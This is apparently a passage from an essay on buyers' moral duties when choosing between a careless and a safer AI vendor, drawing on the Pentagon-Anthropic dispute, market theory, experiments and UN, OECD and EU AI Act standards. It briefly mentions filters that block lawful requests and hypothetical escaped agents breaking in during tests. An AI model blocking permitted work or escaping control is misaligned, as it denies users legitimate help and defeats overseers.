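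The California court set the designation aside in August. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it for Pentagon work, but does not impose a government-wide ban on Anthropic.

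Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Its decision will concern the government's legal powers, but a buyer can act badly without exceeding its legal powers.

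### Do vendors make private law?

Hussain wrote his conditions for consumers, but he bases them on the fact that society creates and maintains market powers, which include the power to sell. If forty banks need a public justification for demanding audits, an AI company seems to need one for deciding what an army may do with its model. Anthropic published its reasons, which could serve as arguments for legislation. But it set the limits without any process that represented the public, so it meets the condition about representation no better than the banks do.

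A vendor can refuse to supply something without controlling what others supply. Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, and offered to help the department move to another provider. His position resembles that of a buyer who wants to avoid complicity. Fortune reports that more than a hundred Google workers asked their company for similar limits. If all the leading vendors had adopted the same limits together, the department would have had no other leading vendor to turn to. That would have been closer to lawmaking, because a few companies would in effect have decided how American forces could use frontier AI.

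Vendors also have a power that buyers lack. The forty firms state their demand before they sign, and A can accept or refuse it, but a limit inside a model keeps operating after the sale, while the customer is using it. The appeals court's majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the contract allowed. A vendor that builds in such limits should therefore disclose them before the sale and agree not to add new ones without notice.

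Vendors may restrict more than the law forbids. B itself wrote many of the safeguards that make it safer than A. Some stop crimes such as hacking, but a cautious filter also blocks lawful requests, such as those from a researcher testing her own network. If a private company could never set stricter limits than the legislature had, B would have to remove some of the protection that makes it safer.

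## Can buyers tell which AI is safer, and do their choices change anything?

Buyers have reason to prefer a safer vendor only if they can tell which vendor is safer and if choosing it would reduce harm. The insurer's figures so far take both conditions as given, since they are based on the assumption that a contract with A adds as much as $0.25m more expected harm a year than one with B. A real purchasing manager would have to estimate that difference herself, and then judge how much of the harm would disappear if she chose B.

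### What prices leave out

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that markets work well partly because buyers need to know little. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without knowing why the price rose. Herzog (2020), in *The epistemic division of labour in markets*, thinks this describes most markets poorly and is unflattering to the people in them. We would normally blame someone who pressed a random button on a machine she knew nothing about, and a buyer who responds only to prices is in a similar position.

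Herzog borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man moving his arm is also pumping water, poisoning a household and helping to overthrow a government. To take responsibility for this, he has to know more than that he is moving his arm. Similarly, "buying software to read claims files" may be a true but incomplete description of what the insurer is doing.

Someone who buys yoghurt in a well-regulated country isn't to blame for not checking that it's safe, because inspectors check the dairy, and courts and journalists monitor the inspectors. Herzog calls these institutions the epistemic infrastructure of a market. They also let dairies compete on flavour and price instead of safety. On her account, buyers can reasonably leave safety to regulators only if someone also monitors the regulators.

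In the global clothing trade, Herzog's main example, much of this infrastructure is missing. Buyers can't find out enough themselves, and they can't point to anyone who has. Herzog assumes that we have a duty to avoid harming others when we easily can, and therefore a duty to find out whether we risk harming them. But the research would overwhelm a single shopper, and it is wasteful for millions of people to look up a fact that one of them could share. She concludes that the duty to inform oneself becomes a duty to help build institutions that provide the information.

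Labels such as Fairtrade are Herzog's second-best solution. They fail if nobody checks them, and when there are too many, shoppers have to research the labels as well as the products. The law also often treats knowledge as a company's private property, so outside groups can't insist on seeing it. Herzog does not discuss AI, but AI buyers face the same obstacle. If a vendor shows its test results only to customers who promise to keep them secret, each customer has to assess the product from scratch.

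### What an AI buyer can read in late 2026

Developers usually publish a system card with each new frontier model, a long document describing how they tested it. Cards typically cover whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and how reliably it refuses dangerous requests. The insurer's staff could read the cards for A's and B's models in a few days. But the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results, although outside testers contribute to some cards. California forbids frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage lying but won't stop them from choosing tests that make their models look safe.

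The UK AI Security Institute, which has nothing to sell, measures what models can do in areas such as hacking and biology and tries to get past their safeguards. It needs developers' cooperation, however, and doesn't certify models as safe. Buyers can also misread its findings, because testers may switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do. A model that does alarming things in such a test may be well protected in the version on sale. The insurer wants to know how often A's other customers will misuse the product with its safeguards on. That depends partly on how closely A monitors their accounts, which a test of the model cannot reveal.

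The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes a safety index that compares developers. A panel of outside experts grades them on matters such as risk assessment, safety plans and disclosure, using public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+. Such grades may distinguish a serious developer from a negligent one, but they can't show whether the difference is worth $100,000 a year to the people an attack might hurt.

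| Source | What it measures | Who checks it | What a buyer still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer's own tests of one model | Mostly the developer, sometimes with outside testers | Whether a rival's model would have done better on the same tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities and how easily safeguards fail | Government experts, if the developer gives them access | How well the vendor monitors its customers |
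| Future of Life Institute index | Companies' safety practices and openness | An expert panel, relying largely on what companies disclose | How much harm one contract adds |

Corporate buyers can often get better-checked documents about data security than about risks to third parties. Many software vendors pay accountants to examine how they protect customers' data, and large customers routinely ask for the report. Information about risks to third parties is scarcer, probably because fewer buyers have asked for it.

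### Could the alternative be worse?

Even if the insurer knows that A is careless, it still has to know whether B is safer. B could have better filters than A but guard its model less well against theft, and a thief could then run the model with no filters at all. *Consumer Responsibility and Obscurity* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2017) describes a similar problem with minerals linked to the conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Electronics manufacturers began to avoid these minerals, partly because they expected boycotts. Violent incidents then increased in many areas, because militias that had been taxing miners turned to looting farming communities.

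The essay also warns that people who believe they have paid extra for a good cause may then give less to other causes. If B is no safer, the insurer has wasted $100,000 and may feel it has done its part.

In *Bad Goods*, a doctoral thesis about global supply chains, Kingston (2019) concludes from such difficulties that individual consumers do not typically have strong moral reasons to shop selectively. In *Can consumers buy responsibly?*, Valor (2008) reviews earlier research, finds that responsible buying is time-consuming, expensive and stressful, and argues that consumers won't be able to do it unless somebody corrects the market failures.

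These conclusions concern people shopping for themselves, but a company can afford more research. In his thesis, Kingston applies the market failures approach to clothing and argues that the worst faults, apart from fraud and coercion, occur when firms undermine or ignore collective attempts to fix a market failure. The insurer can't easily measure the danger from A's model, but it can often find out how A treats such attempts, such as whether it lobbies against incident reporting or refuses outside audits. Neither fact proves that A's safeguards are weak, but customers have reason to worry about a vendor that fights every attempt to check them.

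### How much should a buyer spend on finding out?

Suppose the insurer thinks there is an even chance that A adds $250,000 more harm than B, and an even chance that they are equally safe. If it has to decide now, it should choose B. B costs $100,000 more but avoids $125,000 of harm on average, so society's expected gain is $25,000.

If the insurer could learn the truth first, it would choose B only when A was worse. Society would then gain $150,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $75,000 on average. Knowing the truth is therefore worth $50,000 a year. An investigation that cost $200,000 and stayed accurate for only a year would be a waste, however thorough it was.

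A bank whose contract is fifty times as large would still pay about $200,000 for the investigation, because it would be examining the same two vendors. But if the prices and the harm are also fifty times as large, knowing the truth is worth $2.5m. So ignorance can excuse a small buyer for whom research is too expensive, but it is a poor excuse for the bank. The bank could also publish its findings at little extra cost, and smaller buyers could split the cost of an investigation, as they might for audits.

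### A $1m customer of a $65bn company

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65bn. A $1m contract is about 0.0015% of that. A developer of that size seems unlikely to hire or dismiss a safety researcher because one such customer came or went. If nothing at the developer changes, the hospital is in as much danger after the insurer switches as before. Philosophers call this argument the inefficacy objection.

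The usual reply is that a small chance of a large effect can be worth as much as a certain small effect. Suppose A improves its safeguards only when every fiftieth customer leaves, and each improvement prevents $12.5m of harm. The insurer doesn't know how many customers have already left, so it has a one in fifty chance of prompting an improvement. On average its departure prevents $250,000 of harm, the same as if its contract had directly added that much harm.

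This works only if the chance is about one in fifty. A's revenue may fluctuate so much that its managers don't notice fifty departures, or they may set the safety budget without looking at sales. If the chance is 1 in 500, the insurer spends $100,000 to prevent an average of $25,000 of harm. The philosopher Mark Budolfson has criticised the expected-value reply for this kind of reason. One can't find the effect of one customer simply by dividing the effect of all customers by their number.

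However, B costs $100,000 more, so the insurer's switch benefits society if it achieves at least 40% of the possible $250,000 reduction. In the example with groups of fifty, that requires a chance of at least 1 in 125.

Uncertainty about which vendor is safer makes the test harder to pass. If there is an even chance that A is worse, the possible reduction averages $125,000, and the switch has to achieve 80% of it. If the chance is below 40%, B isn't worth the money even if switching is fully effective. Doubts about which vendor is safer and how well switching works can together rule out B, even when neither would alone.

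If the insurer tells A why it is leaving, the effect could also be larger than the size of its contract suggests. A has 2,000 customers of the insurer's size. If it adopted B's safeguards for all of them, it would prevent $500m of harm a year at a cost of $200m, a net gain of $300m. A one in 3,000 chance of bringing this about would therefore justify the insurer's $100,000. No one knows whether the chance is that high. It is presumably higher if A's sales staff keep hearing the same complaint, and close to zero if the insurer leaves without giving a reason.

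### Will another customer take the insurer's place?

Even if the danger from A grows with its sales, other customers may buy more when the insurer leaves. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, show that one small buyer can affect how much others buy, even though economists usually treat her effect on prices as zero. When she drops out, the price falls very slightly, and everyone else in the market responds. If each of 2,000 customers buys an extra ten-thousandth of a contract, together they replace a fifth of the contract the insurer gave up. In a bigger market the price falls by less but more people respond, so the fraction they replace stays about the same.

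We can calculate the fraction that survives. Suppose the insurer buys one unit less and the price falls by *x*. Sellers offer *s* × *x* fewer units, and other customers buy *d* × *x* more, where *s* and *d* measure how strongly each side responds to price. These two changes must add up to the missing unit, so *x* = 1/(*s* + *d*), and total sales fall by *s*/(*s* + *d*). With the elasticities of supply and demand from the market failures calculation, this is:

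*Es*/(*Es* + *Ed*)

The share of the insurer's reduction that survives equals the share of a tax that buyers bear. If the elasticity of supply (*Es*) is 2 and the elasticity of demand (*Ed*) is 0.5, 80% of the reduction survives, twice the 40% the insurer needs to justify its spending. If the values are swapped, only 20% survives, and the insurer spends $100,000 to prevent $50,000 of harm. The case for leaving A can therefore fail because other buyers replace the insurer's purchases, but not because the insurer is small. Kaufmann and colleagues tell consumers who care about their impact that they do have one and should change their behaviour.

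Their model of two competing products is less encouraging and closer to the choice between A and B. Each buyer takes one unit, and the two products are equally useful, but one does less damage. The market can always settle into a state in which both products sell at the same price and the cleaner one has no advantage. If a conscientious buyer moves to the cleaner product, its price rises very slightly, and a buyer with no preference switches to the other product. Total damage stays the same, so even buyers who care about it have no reason to pay more.

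This result doesn't apply to the insurer's example, which assumes that B can serve any number of customers at the same cost and so never has to turn anyone away. But if B is short of computing power, the insurer may displace a customer who then signs with A, so it should at least ask B whether it has a waiting list. Shortages also matter after the purchase. If B can't expand and A can, a company that gives B more and more work because it thinks its use is harmless pushes other people's work towards A.

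Kaufmann and colleagues also surveyed 2,000 American consumers about eight kinds of goods, including fuel, meat and clothing. They asked how total consumption would change if the respondent bought less or switched to an alternative. About 54% expected a one-to-one effect, and 38% expected a smaller one. Many of the 38% thought they were too small to matter, while some explained that other consumers would offset what they did. So people make mistakes in both directions, and an executive who is sure that one contract changes nothing may be as wrong as a shopper who thinks that each steak she doesn't buy lowers total consumption by a full steak.

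### Do buyers pay to protect strangers?

Some buyers will pay more to avoid harming strangers. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a laboratory market in Switzerland where cheap production harmed third parties and more expensive production reduced the harm. Many consumers and firms kept avoiding the harm, and the responsible products sold at higher prices.

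FORRT's replication database lists one successful replication of *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, from 2019. The 2019 study found that people behaved almost as responsibly when the harm was spread out as when it was concentrated. This matters for AI because weak safeguards can cause either kind of harm. Bartling co-wrote both the original study and the replication, so the replication is not a fully independent check.

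Danz, Engelmann and Kübler (2020), in *Do Legal Standards Affect Ethical Concerns of Consumers?*, tested how legal standards affect this concern. They recruited 640 people in Berlin and divided them into groups of five, with one consumer, two firms and a worker at each firm. In each of 40 rounds, each firm set a price and a wage per unit sold. The consumer saw both offers and could buy up to ten units, each worth 25 points to him. The workers made no decisions. All five would have earned the same if each firm had charged 20 points, paid a wage of 10 and sold the consumer five units.

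Halfway through, the experimenters introduced a minimum wage in some groups and abolished one in the others. The table shows the average wages firms offered and the change in how often consumers bought from the more expensive firm, adjusted for changes in prices and wages.

| Change after round 20 | Wage before | Wage after | Change in unselfish buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage of 3 introduced | 3.51 | 4.72 | 11 points lower |
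| Minimum wage of 6 introduced | 3.74 | 6.92 | 25 points lower |
| Minimum wage of 3 abolished | 4.92 | 3.33 | 11 points higher |
| Minimum wage of 6 abolished | 6.69 | 3.20 | 24 points higher |

The consumers seem to have reasoned rather like the insurer's executive. Once a legal standard existed, they left more of the workers' welfare to the law, even when the legal minimum was only 3 and an equal split required 10. A weak AI law could similarly reassure buyers before it makes anyone much safer.

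But the workers were better off with the minimum wage. When the experimenters abolished it, consumers became more generous, but not nearly enough to make up for the workers' loss. On this evidence, someone choosing between a law and buyers' goodwill to protect third parties should choose the law. Danz and colleagues caution that the net effect depends on the market. An AI law that required only a little paperwork might do less good than the buyers' concern it displaced.

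The experiment also suggests that buyers can have an effect even if they only occasionally choose the more expensive firm. When the two prices differed, consumers bought something from the more expensive firm only 23% of the time. Yet in groups that had not yet experienced a minimum wage, firms offered an average wage of 4.38 points if the consumer ever did this and 2.16 if the consumer never did. The experimenters did not assign consumers to be generous, so they can't prove that generosity raised wages. But firms in both kinds of group had offered similar wages in the first round, before they knew how their consumer would behave.

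### "If I don't, someone else will"

People may also behave worse because they believe someone else would take their place, whether or not that is true. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir studied whether people excuse a selfish act by saying that a competitor would do it anyway. They report that their data are consistent with a clear social norm limiting the effect of this excuse. The 2017 working paper of the same title made the stronger claim that people did not use the excuse when the act was immoral under a social norm. The later wording better reflects what the experiments established.

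According to *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, researchers have mostly studied this excuse outside markets. Giorgia Romagnoli and her colleagues studied it within them, comparing markets where people traded one unit with markets where they could trade several, so that others could more easily make the deals a scrupulous trader refused. The University of Bologna's summary of their work reports that moral restraint disappeared completely in the multi-unit markets, mainly because people believed others would trade anyway. Experience of the market also led people to underestimate how moral others were. Danzer and Holzmann likewise find that such excuses make selfish consumption feel less immoral and change people's beliefs about how common it is.

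Companies have a fairly clear norm against buying stolen goods, but none yet against buying from a careless AI developer. If the experiments are a guide, purchasing managers will therefore be persuaded by the excuse that other customers would buy anyway, and will overestimate how many of their rivals choose on price alone. The excuse may still be partly true, so an executive who relies on it should have to estimate how much of the contract other customers would replace. There would still be a good case for B if they replaced 20% of it, but not if they replaced 80%.

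### From the laboratory to the purchasing department

The consumer in Berlin knew exactly what each firm paid its worker, while the insurer has to estimate a small probability of harm from documents that A may have written itself. The consumer was also the only customer of both firms, so he is more like the group of forty large companies demanding audits than like the insurer.

The stakes were also small. At 200 points to the euro, a consumer who bought ten units from a firm charging two points more gave up ten cents. The insurer would give up $100,000, but the manager who signs the contract would not pay it herself. She might spend her company's money more freely than her own, or she might worry about explaining to her boss why she turned down the cheaper bid. These experiments can't show which is more common.

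Companies also buy through committees and scoring sheets. If the sheet has a line for risks to outsiders, the company may keep considering them long after an individual shopper would have lost interest, but without that line a conscientious employee may have no chance to raise them. The Berlin results are therefore a poor basis for predicting that a new AI law will make companies 11 points less concerned about safety. The experiments are more useful for showing what could happen. For example, a law could make buyers relax, or rivals' behaviour could become an excuse.

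### What size changes

The insurer has a fairly good case for leaving most of this work to regulators, because it can't easily tell which AI is safer and its choice has little effect. Its staff could spend weeks comparing system cards and still be unsure that A was worse. Even if they were right about A, they wouldn't know whether leaving it achieved 10% or 90% of the possible reduction in harm. A regulator could require A to improve without having to guess how A would respond to losing a customer. The case is weaker when A's failings are notorious, because the insurer then knows without investigating that it should look elsewhere.

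The case for leaving safety to regulators is much weaker for a bank that spends $200m a year with A, a tenth of A's revenue. It can demand test results before it signs and send its own engineers to question A's. It can also make the contract depend on a particular improvement and see whether A makes it, which shows whether the bank's choice has an effect. If A can fix a weakness for $5m, it is very unlikely to risk $200m a year by refusing. This power raises the problem of private lawmaking again, but a company with such power can't claim to be too small to matter.

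Herzog's argument also limits how far the smallest buyers can use their ignorance as an excuse. If the insurer chooses A because it can't tell which vendor is safer, it has a reason to want vendors to disclose more. It can't consistently give that excuse and then pay a trade association to oppose a law that would require that disclosure.

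## What would each view have a buyer do?

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which governments have endorsed, conflict with the executive's argument. Under the principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies, and companies must respect human rights. The companies' responsibility goes further than obeying national law, and it does not depend on whether states can or will meet theirs. So the insurer can't excuse a failure to respect human rights by saying that the regulator failed too, or that its contract with A is legal.

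The United Nations principles create no new legal obligations, so nobody can fine the insurer for ignoring them. They also cover only human rights, not every externality. An attack that kills hospital patients plainly affects human rights, but a break-in that sets a software company back by a weekend may not, though Heath's duty covers both.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

Under the principles, a company can cause harm, contribute to it, or be linked to it through a business relationship without contributing. John Ruggie, the political scientist who drafted the principles, explained in a letter about labour rights that each situation carries a different responsibility (Ruggie 2016). A company that causes harm must stop. One that contributes must end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm. Leverage here means the ability to change the conduct of whoever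 is doing the harm. A company that is only linked to the harm should also use its leverage, but it does not have to compensate the victims, according to Debevoise and Enodo's *Practical Meaning of Involvement* (2017), a draft guide for companies.

An AI customer can be in any of these positions. The insurer causes harm if it refuses honest claims that its software wrongly flags as fraud.

Harm can also occur while a vendor is making the product. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, gives the example of a company that buys labelled images to train a system for detecting skin cancer. The supplier's workers suffer from looking at graphic images all day, and the OECD says the company buying the images is directly linked to that harm. By the same reasoning, the insurer would probably be linked to a break-in by A's agents during tests of the model the insurer uses, at least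 if the agents exposed patients' records.

It is harder to say whether the insurer is linked to the attack on the hospital by another of A's customers. On the more natural reading it is not, because the attack comes from neither the insurer's use of the model nor the making of it. In the same way, a farmer who buys a lorry is not linked to a smuggler who bought one from the same factory. The claims service would work equally well with strong safeguards, which counts against the reply that A's weak ones are part of the product the insurer pays for. Under the United Nations principles, the executive's argument fails in general, but the insurer may have no duty in the case that makes the argument look worst.

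The insurer might still contribute to the attack by paying A. The OECD says a company contributes to harm if it facilitates the harm or gives someone an incentive to cause it, provided the contribution is substantial. A customer that provides 0.05% of A's revenue hardly qualifies, but a bank that provides 10% and demands discounts it knows A will fund by cutting its monitoring staff might well.

The OECD says that a company linked to a harm through a supplier may come to contribute to that harm if it keeps buying without trying to reduce it. So an insurer that renews its contract every year after A's break-ins, and never raises them, gradually loses the defence that it was only a customer.

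### Before and after signing

Under the United Nations principles, a company with too little leverage to change a supplier's conduct should try to gain more, for example by working with other customers. If that fails, it should consider leaving, taking into account any harm that leaving would do. Leaving is harder when the supplier is "crucial", meaning that its product is essential and has no reasonable alternative. A is not crucial to the insurer, because B does the same work for $1.1m. The principles don't specify how much more a reasonable alternative may cost, but 10% more seems reasonable and three times the price might not.

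The OECD treats leaving a supplier as a last resort and warns that it may be impossible where only a handful of companies develop general-purpose models. Both standards also encourage companies to look into a supplier before signing. Before it signs, the insurer can avoid A for $100,000 a year. Three years later, it may have trained its staff on A's service and built its records around that service, so switching would cost, say, another $600,000. A buyer that wants to treat leaving as a last resort should therefore be more demanding when it first chooses a supplier.

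### What the OECD asks of AI users

Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* dates the OECD's guidance to 19 February 2026. The guidance is voluntary, though the OECD says all its members, 17 other governments and the EU back it. The guidance treats companies that use AI as a separate group. OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations, says this group ranges from banks and manufacturers to hospitals and universities.

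Under the guidance, a user should list its uses of AI and decide which need a closer look. Low-risk uses may not need one. If it flags a vendor as high-risk, it should ask the vendor which standards it has committed to, which dangers it has found, what it has done about them and by when, how it measures the results, and whether it helps to put harm right. If the vendor won't answer, the user can consult safety ratings or academic studies while it keeps asking. The OECD also suggests that users test the system themselves where they can.

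But a user does not have to inspect everything. The OECD recommends concentrating on "control points", the few companies on which many others depend, and gives foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products are built on) as a possible example. A buyer that confirms such a company is checking for harm has some assurance about everything that depends on it. This resembles the executive's argument with its missing premise supplied, because the buyer confirms that someone else's checks take place before relying on them. But the OECD recommends this approach partly because regulators and auditors usually watch control points already, and in late 2026 that is only partly true of frontier developers.

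The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) is about organisations that buy AI rather than develop it. It confirms that a company's responsibility extends to systems other companies have built. But it deals mainly with "narrow AI", systems for particular tasks, and does not directly cover how developers make them. It is therefore more useful to an insurer worried about unfair claims decisions than to one worried about A's escaped agents.

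### The buyer's own use

European law also concentrates on what buyers do with AI. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of that part of the AI Act, lists the duties of deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. They must:

- follow the provider's instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight
- make sure that any data they control is relevant and representative
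- monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines
- report serious incidents at once, first to the provider and then to the authorities
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell employees, and people about whom the system helps to make decisions, that they are using it

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that these duties have been postponed to December 2027 for most of the systems concerned. Some deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use a system. The European Commission's *Recital 96* mentions insurers as an example, but the law firm Freshfields explains that the duty concerns risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A tool that only reads claims and drafts letters may fall outside it, but the duty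 would apply if the insurer later used the same model to set health premiums.

The insurer could comply with all of these rules and still buy from the more dangerous vendor instead of B, because the Act makes developers responsible for dangers in the model itself. That division of responsibility is sensible if the Commission enforces the developers' obligations.

The insurer's excuses are much weaker for its own use of AI than for its choice of vendor. It can't say that its effect is too small to matter, because its own decision leaves a policyholder without her money. Nor can it say that another customer would have taken its place, because no other company decides her claim. All the theories leave the insurer with duties over its own use of AI, and even the executive accepts those the law imposes, so the disagreement is about the hospital.

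### Six duties in order of cost

The duties a buyer might have towards outsiders differ greatly in cost. The table gives rough, invented figures for the insurer.

| Possible duty | Cost to the insurer |
|---|---|
| Not lobbying against safety rules | Almost nothing |
| Asking for test results and incident reports | $5,000 of staff time |
| Preferring the safer vendor when the price difference is small | Up to $20,000 a year |
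| Joining shared standards, such as the audit fund | $50,000 a year |
| Backing regulation with a serious contribution | $100,000 |
| Refusing to buy frontier AI at all | At least $400,000 a year |

The order can change. A letter supporting a bill costs less than a share of the audit fund, and at the actual price difference of $100,000, choosing B costs as much as the campaign.

Staying out of a lobbying campaign costs a buyer a little money. If a bill would raise AI prices by 3%, the insurer would pay A an extra $30,000 a year. But if the insurer's opposition would lower the bill's chance of passing by only one percentage point, staying silent costs it $300 a year on average. It is hard to see what could excuse a company from a duty that costs so little. The United Nations principles say that companies should not undermine a state's ability to protect human rights, and that their purchasing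 and lobbying should be consistent with their own responsibilities. An insurer whose purchasing staff ask A for incident reports should not let its lobbyists oppose a law that requires them.

Asking questions is also easy to justify. Suppose the insurer would choose A unless the answers persuaded it to choose B. If A really is worse and the switch is fully effective, society gains $150,000 a year, so the $5,000 spent on asking is worthwhile if the questions have more than a 1 in 30 chance of leading to that switch. A vendor's refusal to answer is informative too, particularly if its rival answers readily.

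Joining a shared standard makes sense only if enough others join, and the OECD repeatedly reminds companies that cooperate this way to obey competition law.

Backing regulation may do more good than any of the cheaper steps, but it can't always replace them. Under the United Nations principles, work to promote human rights does not offset a failure to respect them. If the insurer is linked to harm that A does, it still has a duty to use what leverage it can, even if it donates to a campaign.

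Giving up frontier AI would rarely be justified on the insurer's figures. The insurer gains $400,000 a year from B, the safer vendor, which adds $50,000 of expected harm. That harm would have to be eight times as large before society was better off without the technology. But a high cost does not always excuse a buyer. If the insurer discovered that its software was refusing honest claims and that nobody could fix it, the insurer would have to stop using the software for that purpose, even if it lost the whole $500,000.

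### The insurer's choice on seven views

The next table assumes the law of late 2026 and a contract that adds $0.30m of expected harm with A and $0.05m with B. None of the philosophers discussed this choice, so the verdicts on A and B are all inferences. The last column gives the step in each inference that is most open to doubt.

| View | A or B? | Other duties | Most doubtful step |
|---|---|---|---|
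| Simple division | May take A | Obey the law | That regulators are doing their part |
| Rawls | No clear answer, unless taking A is careless enough to count as injuring people | Managers should support a law on safeguards if the burden is small | When a purchase becomes careless |
| Heath | Take B | Don't oppose rules that correct market failures | That his duty about externalities covers buyers |
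| Singer | Can't ignore safety just because it is the state's job | More from powerful firms; perhaps also consider how vendors pay their staff | Extending his argument from equality to safety |
| Hassoun | Take B if paying A supports rights violations | Often political action, such as advocacy | That careless safeguards violate rights |
| Hussain | May take A if the market is reasonably well managed | Meet his six conditions before trying to reform A | That the AI market is well managed |
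| United Nations | Investigate both; A may be acceptable | Use leverage; don't undermine regulation | Whether an attack by another customer is linked to the insurer |

Only the simple division lets the insurer choose A without asking about safety or the state of the market. Heath would have it make a rough estimate of the extra harm, while Hassoun would have it look more at what kind of wrong A is involved in. An insurer that follows Singer may also have to consider that A pays its cleaners less than B does, which Heath would tell it to ignore.

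If the insurer tells A that it will return once A hires an auditor, then on Hussain's view it should meet his conditions. Under the United Nations principles, a company linked to harm caused by A should use its leverage this way. The two views conflict most over a large bank, because it has the most leverage and Hussain would most want to limit its power.

### If the law were stronger or weaker

If regulators prevented 90% of the harm from both vendors, Heath's duty would let the insurer choose A. Rawls and Hassoun would have the working institutions they assume, at least for this danger, and Hussain would have a better managed market. Singer's complaint about the cleaners would remain, because a law on AI safety wouldn't change their pay.

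With no law, the simple division still lets the insurer take A. It gives the same answer whether regulators prevent nearly all the harm or none of it, which is a good reason to reject it. The United Nations standard also stays the same, because it never depended on the state doing its part, but it would be harder to meet. California's law makes large developers publish safety plans, and without such laws the insurer would have to get that information itself.

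On Hussain's view, ordinary buying becomes harder to defend, because a market that leaves such dangers unregulated is hard to call well managed. Campaigns become easier to justify, because the insurer is acting on an issue that no legislature has addressed. Heath's duty to avoid A stays the same, but more companies may have an excuse for breaking it, since no rule stops their competitors from saving money by using a careless vendor. For Rawls, the managers' task now includes helping to create institutions, as well as supporting and improving existing ones.

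### Households and governments

The United Nations and OECD standards for companies don't apply to a family with an AI subscription. The AI Act also exempts people from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Rawls's natural duties apply to the family because they are duties of individuals, and Hassoun's constraints apply because she wrote them with consumers in mind.

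Suppose the family could subscribe to A for $240 a year or B for $264. If harm grows in proportion to price, A adds $60 more harm than B, and a family that knew this should pay the extra $24 for B. But the family probably doesn't know. Finding out which vendor was worse was worth $50,000 a year on the insurer's $1m contract, so it is worth about $12 a year on the family's subscription. That might justify spending five minutes on a published safety rating, but not an evening reading a system card. Under partial regulation, the family may therefore usually choose by price, unless A's failings are so notorious that the family already knows about them. If there were no law, the family would have more reason to vote for one, but it would have no more time to inspect vendors.

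For a national government, the simple division fails when regulation is partial as well as when there is none, because filling the gap is the government's own job. Under the United Nations principles, a state keeps its human rights obligations when it hires companies to provide services that affect those rights, and it must be able to oversee those companies. It should also use its purchases, including contract terms, to promote respect for human rights. So if no law required A to tell victims about break-ins, a tax office could require this in its contract while the government drafted the law. Once a strong law was in force, the tax office could buy on price and quality, much as the insurer does.

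The official standards treat a town council differently from an insurer, although the council has no more power to regulate AI. Under the United Nations principles, states should make local agencies that shape business practices observe the state's human rights obligations. These agencies probably include a council that buys on a large scale. The European Commission's *Article 27* also requires public bodies to assess the effect of most high-risk systems on fundamental rights, including systems for which a private company would have no such duty. OECD Watch complains that the OECD's guidance, by comparison, does not specifically address governments' use of AI or the danger that repressive governments will misuse it.
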